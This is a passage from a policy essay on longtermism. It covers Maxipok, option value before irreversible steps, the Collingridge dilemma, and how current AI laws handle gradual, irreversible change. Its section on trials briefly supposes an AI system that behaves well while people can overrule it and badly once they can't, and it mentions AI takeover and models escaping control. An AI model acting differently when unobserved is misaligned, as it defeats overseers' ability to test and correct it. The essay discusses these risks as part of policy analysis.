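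He also thinks most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would be existential catastrophes. If he is right, following Maxipok will usually lead to the same choices as a full calculation of expected value. The world-government case proves that Maxipok can lead to the wrong choice, but not that it often does.

MacAskill and Assadi want to replace Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events around which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These include existential risks as well as the rights of digital minds and the division of space. Cotton-Barratt replies that they haven't shown that people would do better by trying to follow this advice than by trying to follow Maxipok. That seems fair, because it is usually easier to tell whether a policy reduces the risk of a pandemic than whether it makes the next million years 0.1% better.

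### If everything short of extinction fades

A persistence sceptic might defend Maxipok without relying on Dichotomy. If the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade, so will those of a slightly worse constitution, and only survival will matter in the long run. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this argument supports a narrower rule, Max-PS, which says to maximise the probability that the civilisation humans began will survive. A permanent world tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, but a consistent sceptic expects any tyranny to end and so has no special long-run reason to prevent one.

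If AI systems killed everyone and built their own civilisation, the civilisation that humans began would arguably have survived. The narrower rule, Max-PS, would then give no support to work on alignment, which Ord ranked as the highest priority in *The Precipice*.

Estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on this definition. In Tremlett's symposium, one participant puts the chance that all intelligent life from Earth will die out this century far below 1%, largely because he counts surviving AI systems as intelligent life. MacAskill gives a 1–5% chance that we pass the point of no return, after which humans are gone and no comparable species ever evolves. Greg Colbourn, who doesn't think AI successors would count, gives about a 90% chance that misaligned superintelligence will wipe out the living world this century unless governments enforce a global ban on developing it.

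### The future as an area under a curve

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, offers another way to compare these effects. He imagines a graph of humanity's value at each moment over time. The total value of the future is the area under the curve, and the value of a change is the area between the curves with and without it. If the future lasts *T* years and has an average value of *A* a year, it is worth *A* × *T*.

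In the table, *v*(0) is the yearly value now and *v*(*T*) is the yearly value at humanity's end. The benefits are approximate for the first two changes and are calculated with the date of that end held fixed.

| Change | What happens to the future | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything happens *d* years earlier | *d* × (*v*(*T*) − *v*(0)) |
| Speed-up | Progress runs *f* times as fast | (1 − 1/*f*) × *T* × (*v*(*T*) − *A*) |
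| Gain | Every year is better by a fixed amount *g* | *g* × *T* |
| Enhancement | Every year is *f* times as good | (*f* − 1) × *A* × *T* |
| Less existential risk soon | Survival becomes *f* times as likely | (*f* − 1) × *A* × *T* |

The last two formulas are the same. If the chance of survival rises from 80% to 81%, *f* is 81/80, or 1.0125, so the improvement is worth as much as making every future year 1.25% better. The world government multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.01 and the value of each year by 0.95, so expected value falls to about 96% of the original.

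The benefit of an advancement doesn't grow with the length of the future. If humanity lasted a million years, most of them at a level far above today's, bringing all progress forward by a year would be worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. If faster progress also brought humanity's end forward by a year, the only net effect would be to lose a year at today's level. On this account, getting AI sooner is a weak reason to hurry unless it also reduces some risk or leads to better values.

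Ord thinks an enhancement counts in full only if nobody would have made the same improvement later. Preventing an existential catastrophe meets that condition more easily, because such a catastrophe is by definition irreversible, or nearly so. An enhancement could meet it too, mainly in cases of lock-in.

### Reasons that don't depend on the far future

Ord acknowledges that adding up value over time leaves out any part of morality that isn't about value, such as personal freedoms or rules that nobody may break. Several objections to the star-system treaty rest on these parts of morality, and they would apply even if the treaty lapsed after eighty years.

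People born after the signing never consented to the treaty. The same is true of people born under a constitution, but most of them can at least try to change it. Later generations can neither agree to the treaty's shares nor refuse them. They also lose some of their power to govern themselves, because voting for new shares will have no effect. This would be a loss even if the AI systems that enforced the treaty had chosen the shares more wisely than the voters would have.

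The treaty is also unfair between generations, since its signatories made a choice that they denied to everyone after them. But fairness doesn't rule out all binding decisions. Thorstad describes existential risk as a coordination problem between generations, because each can do much more about the dangers of its own century than about later ones. A generation that feared its successors would be careless might bind them to keep dangerous weapons banned. Those successors would have much less reason to complain about that than about a treaty that kept the best star systems for the signatories' heirs.

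People alive now also have a personal stake in the choice. Suppose a woman expects to live another forty years. A 1% risk of dying soon in a bioweapon attack shortens her expected life by 0.4 years, while a life that is 5% worse is equivalent to losing two years. If she bears the full 5% loss, she should reject the world government for her own sake. But if the loss is mainly one of moral diversity that only later generations would miss, she gains overall from the government.

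Her interests may also favour taking large risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will die unless medicine improves enormously, so he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting for their sake. In a discussion of the paper, he says this isn't the view he would endorse all things considered, though it might be part of a more plausible one. A calculation based on people's own years of life also leaves out much that they care about, such as what happens to their children.

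### The case for putting existential risk first

Extinction is worse than the treaty on most of these grounds as well. It would kill billions of people without their consent, end self-government, and leave nothing to later generations. People who survive an unfair settlement might at least find an unforeseen way to change it.

The stakes of existential risk may be smaller than Bostrom's figures suggest. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving the billion years in his example, humanity would have to keep its extinction risk below about two in a million per century. Many researchers put existential risk this century at 15–20%. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity could expect only about four more centuries, and eliminating this century's risk would add one more. Thorstad concludes that preventing extinction may not be better than helping people in poor countries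 today. Bentham's Bulldog disagrees in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), stressing how many people could live good lives in the future.

Thorstad's correction does little to change how extinction and lasting social change rank against each other. In MacAskill and Assadi's formula, a shorter future reduces existential impact and trajectory impact by the same proportion. Both impacts would be large again if the danger were high now but soon fell to a permanently low level.

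A better reason to put existential risk first is that people agree on preventing it. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that could end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. In Tremlett's symposium, Tyler John describes attempts to improve the long-run trajectory as "longterm power grabs" by people with particular values, though he calls this view cynical and oversimplified. Someone who works to prevent a pandemic doesn't need to know which constitution is best, and if she is wrong about it, she does much less harm than someone trying to make a constitution permanent.

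The philosopher Andreas Mogensen adds in the same debate that extinction is stable in a way that changes to values and institutions usually aren't. He accepts that lock-in would be an exception. MacAskill thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, but Mogensen's first reaction is that extinction is at least as likely.

MacAskill instead concludes from the wide agreement about extinction that one more person might achieve more by working on decisions about other star systems. He sees almost no demand for good decisions of that kind, but expects governments to spend more on preventing extinction as the danger becomes clearer. The US government values a reduction in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. By that measure, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to cut 0.1 percentage points from the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. Other participants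 doubt that a figure meant for choices about small risks can show what a country would pay to avoid extinction.

The comparison also depends on how sure people are that survival would be good. One participant in *Discussion Thread* (2025) thinks the future is probably good if civilisation survives, but is more confident that improving it would be worthwhile, provided people know how. MacAskill recalls a similar doubt about whether people could reduce AI risk. In the early days he was very sceptical that anyone could do much about an AI takeover, but years of research and new organisations proved him wrong.

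People don't always have to choose between reducing existential risk and influencing these changes. Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power reduces existential risk by making a permanent worldwide tyranny less likely. It also reduces the chance that a merely selfish group will take most of the star systems and use them moderately badly. The choice is harder when the safest arrangement is also the one that later generations would most want to change, as with the world government.

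## How should people decide when a step may be irreversible?

Suppose governments have drafted the star-system treaty but haven't yet switched on the AI systems that will enforce it. Once the systems are running, nobody will be able to stop them. The governments think there is a 60% chance that the treaty will prevent wars and serve later generations well, an outcome worth +100. They see a 40% chance that it will fix a bad division in place, an outcome worth −100. The expected value of switching the systems on today is

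0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20.

This is better than never switching them on, which is worth 0. But suppose ten years of study would show which case holds. The governments could then go ahead only if the treaty was good, so waiting would be worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

before the cost of delay. Waiting is therefore better if the delay costs less than 40 and the study really does settle the matter.

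### The value of waiting

Economists developed this argument in 1974 for decisions such as whether to build on unspoiled land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. They showed that people who replace uncertain benefits with their averages, and decide as if they will never learn more, choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. These people ignore option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher called their version of it "quasi-option value".

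If *V* is the uncertain value of acting, then acting now is worth the average of *V*. Waiting for full information is worth the average of whichever turns out to be larger, *V* or 0. The difference is the average loss that waiting avoids, which here is 0.4 × 100, or 40. This figure doesn't depend on the size of the possible gain. If a good treaty were worth 1,000, acting now would be worth 560 and waiting 600, still a difference of 40, although a delay would probably lose more value.

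The argument applies only to steps that people can't reverse. If the governments could switch the systems off, they could start today, watch what happened, and stop if the treaty turned out badly.

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, concludes from Arrow and Fisher's work that AI systems designed to maximise expected value will commit too early. That isn't quite right, because the 60 in the example is itself an expected value. The mistake is to leave the later choice out of the calculation, and an AI system could include it as easily as a person. Li also cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought people should give catastrophic outcomes extra weight when they can't reverse them. Option value doesn't require this extra weight, since the example treats a gain of 100 and a loss of 100 as equally important and still favours waiting.

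### When waiting is a mistake

The governments might learn very little from ten years of study. Suppose the study gives the right verdict with probability *a*, whichever case holds, and the governments follow it. Waiting is then worth 100*a* − 40. If the study is right 90% of the time, waiting is worth 50. At 80% it is worth 40, so waiting is no longer worthwhile if the delay causes losses of more than 20. At 60% it is worth only 20, the same as acting now, so the study is useless. The governments already have a 60% chance of being right if they go ahead without it.

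A rival could also act first. Suppose there is a chance *r* that another alliance will switch on its own enforcement systems during the ten years, and that its treaty would be worth −20 on average. Waiting is then worth 60 − 80*r*, which is better than acting now only if *r* is below 50%. But if the rival's treaty would be worth 20, the same as the governments' own hasty one, they lose nothing by waiting, however likely the rival is to act. A rival is therefore a reason to hurry only if its treaty would be worse than one's own, but each side in a race tends to believe this about the other.

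Delay also causes irreversible losses. About 60 million people die each year. If faster medical progress would prevent even 1% of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in about six million more deaths. Bostrom bases his comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery on losses like these. They are a serious objection to delaying all AI, but a weak one to delaying the treaty, since researchers can use AI to develop drugs without anyone giving it command of an army.

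### The Collingridge dilemma

People often can't learn a technology's effects by studying it in advance. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that a new technology is easy to change while its effects are still unknown. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples is a British royal commission early in the twentieth century, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

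If the governments can learn about AI enforcement only by using it, ten years of waiting will teach them nothing, and waiting will be worth no more than acting now. A small trial may be a way out. They could let the systems enforce a fishing agreement for a few years, with human forces able to overrule them. Suppose a bad result would cost 10 and the trial would show whether the full treaty was a good idea. This plan is worth

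0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56

before the cost of delay, nearly as much as free and perfect information.

Trials have limits too. An AI system might behave well while people can overrule it and badly once they can't. Some effects also appear only on a large scale. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, for example, nothing is locked in until one technology gets far enough ahead, so a trial with three users wouldn't reveal the risk of lock-in.

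Collingridge advised relying less on prediction and preferring technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct. This may mean accepting a technology that works slightly less well. It also suggests that the ability to change course is worth some sacrifice, and several proposals for AI try to preserve that ability.

### Ways to keep options open

Forethought suggests that major treaties, particularly on space resources and the rights of digital minds, should include explicit reauthorisation clauses. These clauses address the danger that AI will enforce a law or treaty after most people have turned against it. They can also change who has a veto. In the example, every signatory has to agree to any amendment, so the rich countries can block changes to the treaty. If every signatory also had to agree to renew it, the poor countries could block renewal.

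An expiry date makes a treaty a weaker promise, so a country that expects to decline may refuse to sign and go to war instead. An expiry date also doesn't guarantee that anyone will reconsider the terms. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to keep it going, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. If AI systems enforced a treaty, their builders would also have to design them to stop enforcing it when it expired. Even then, the expiry would not remove anyone who had already settled the star systems.

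Forethought also suggests a temporary ban on claiming or settling space resources, which would stop the first arrivals or the richest bidders from permanently dividing the stars among themselves. If a distant star is useful for a billion years, waiting a century loses only about one ten-millionth of that time. Delaying projects closer to Earth, such as asteroid mining and orbital power stations, would sacrifice more, so the ban should probably exempt them.

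The harder problem is that whoever breaks a ban gains an advantage. A ban also helps only if a later division would be fairer. Countries may find it easier to agree on equal shares now, while none knows who will be strongest, than after one has built superintelligence. A ban that lasted until then might let that country set the rules, so a ban would work better if governments used the time to negotiate.

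Staged deployment means releasing a system to a few users, then to more, and taking irreversible steps such as publishing a model's weights last, if at all. It reduces the risk from unforeseen faults and from dependence that builds up before anyone has assessed it. But most users have to wait longer for the benefits, and the people who get the best systems early have abilities that everyone else lacks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify this exclusive access as one way a small group could stage a coup. Companies could reduce that danger by giving early access to outside auditors and several branches of government as well as their own staff.

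Maintaining human skills would make people less dependent on AI. An electricity company could have its engineers run part of the grid without AI for a week each year, and a hospital could have some doctors regularly practise without it. This would take time that AI would have saved, and it might harm patients. The inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found more polyps with AI than without it, so practising without AI could mean missing some, unless the AI checked the images afterwards. In Park and colleagues' model, people had to do 40% of their work themselves to keep more than half their skill. Few companies would accept that if their competitors didn't have to. It would be much cheaper to pay a small group of experts to practise and teach each essential skill. They could preserve the knowledge but might be too few to run a country's hospitals in an emergency.

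Slowing AI development would help with nearly every route to irreversible change. Institutions would have more time to adapt, and a country with a short lead would need longer to turn it into permanent dominance. But a slowdown would also sacrifice far more than the other proposals, because it would delay medical progress and other benefits AI might provide. Forethought mentions international agreements and limits on computing power as possible methods. Countries would have to check each other's compliance, and a powerful world authority created to do this might be hard to remove. A slowdown is easier to reverse than most of the changes it guards against, although ending one could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities if companies had kept stockpiling chips. As with any delay, its value depends on what people learn in the meantime.

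Some of these proposals are far more burdensome than others, so they should be judged separately. Expiry clauses, a ban limited to distant stars, and small groups of experts seem worthwhile even if permanent change is unlikely. Justifying a slowdown of AI as a whole would require much more confidence that the danger is real, or that people would use the extra time well.

### Do official rules cover such changes?

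Most official rules on advanced AI concern sudden disasters. Some also mention irreversible effects, but few could do much about a gradual change that killed nobody.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Could it address gradual, irreversible change? |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI | Not binding | Partly, by keeping the final decision with people |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Partly, when a developer assesses its own model |
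| California's SB 53 | In force | Hardly at all |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Possibly, through limits on pace and minimum human oversight |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Only if the regulator considers such changes when it approves models |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Hardly at all in its July version |

UNESCO's member states recommended in 2021 that people make the final decision whenever a decision's effects may be irreversible or hard to reverse. This fits a case such as an AI system recommending that a court take a child from its parents. It fits gradual disempowerment less well, because a minister who approves every law that an AI drafts for her is still formally making the final decision. The treaty would also satisfy the recommendation, since human governments chose to sign it.

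The European Commission describes the EU's code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, which is binding. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose AI models, while its third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of the most advanced ones. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes difficulty of reversal among the characteristics that can make a risk systemic. It also lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always assess, so it covers at least some ways AI could change what people believe. Developers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But each company assesses its own models, and no single company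 would be the cause if people's ideas narrowed because dozens of models gave similar answers.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law's text (California Legislature, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

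This threshold measures how large a harm is, not whether it is permanent. A cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage would count even if the victims repaired everything within a year. If doctors across California lost a skill and 500 more patients died over the next decade, those deaths would not count, because no single incident caused them. Lost wages would not count either, because they aren't property damage, nor would the loss of all political influence if no one was injured.

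*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals in Congress. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, much as the Trump administration already does informally. That would create a useful pause, but a regulator who looked only for danger would still approve a safe model that everyone later came to depend on.

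The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a threshold much like California's, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Independent assessors would also judge whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test leaves out option value. Switching on the treaty's enforcement systems today would pass, because its expected value is 20, even though waiting might be worth 60. However, the bill is designed to keep the government's own powers reversible. A final emergency order against a model would expire after 90 days, and the government could renew it only if it again found the danger imminent.

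The draft Great American AI Act would have made companies disclose mass layoffs caused by AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Disclosure could have helped show how quickly the economy was coming to need people less, though it wouldn't have stopped any layoffs. In July, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced only the draft's core provisions on frontier AI as the FRONTIER Act (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*), and its nine sections don't mention layoffs.

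The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering gradual change. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require companies to keep a set level of meaningful human oversight. In effect, the government could ban fully automated AI research. Other parts of the bill are better suited to sudden harm. Its emergency powers apply to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and developers would be liable when their models harmed others through unintended actions. Developers would have no such liability if their AI systems enforced an unjust treaty as intended.

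Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. By then, the AI Futures Project expects AI to have already replaced the best human AI researchers. The Act's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but they can't help much with a change that never looks like an emergency.

Legislators have good reasons to prefer thresholds based on deaths and damage. Courts can measure both, whereas people disagree about whether a social change is harmful or permanent. A government with the power to block any change it considered irreversible could use that power to protect itself from reform. Narrower rules would be safer. For example, a law could require hospitals and power companies to show every year that they can operate for a month without their AI supplier. Such a law would not address treaties or beliefs,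 but inspectors could check compliance, and a later parliament could repeal it.
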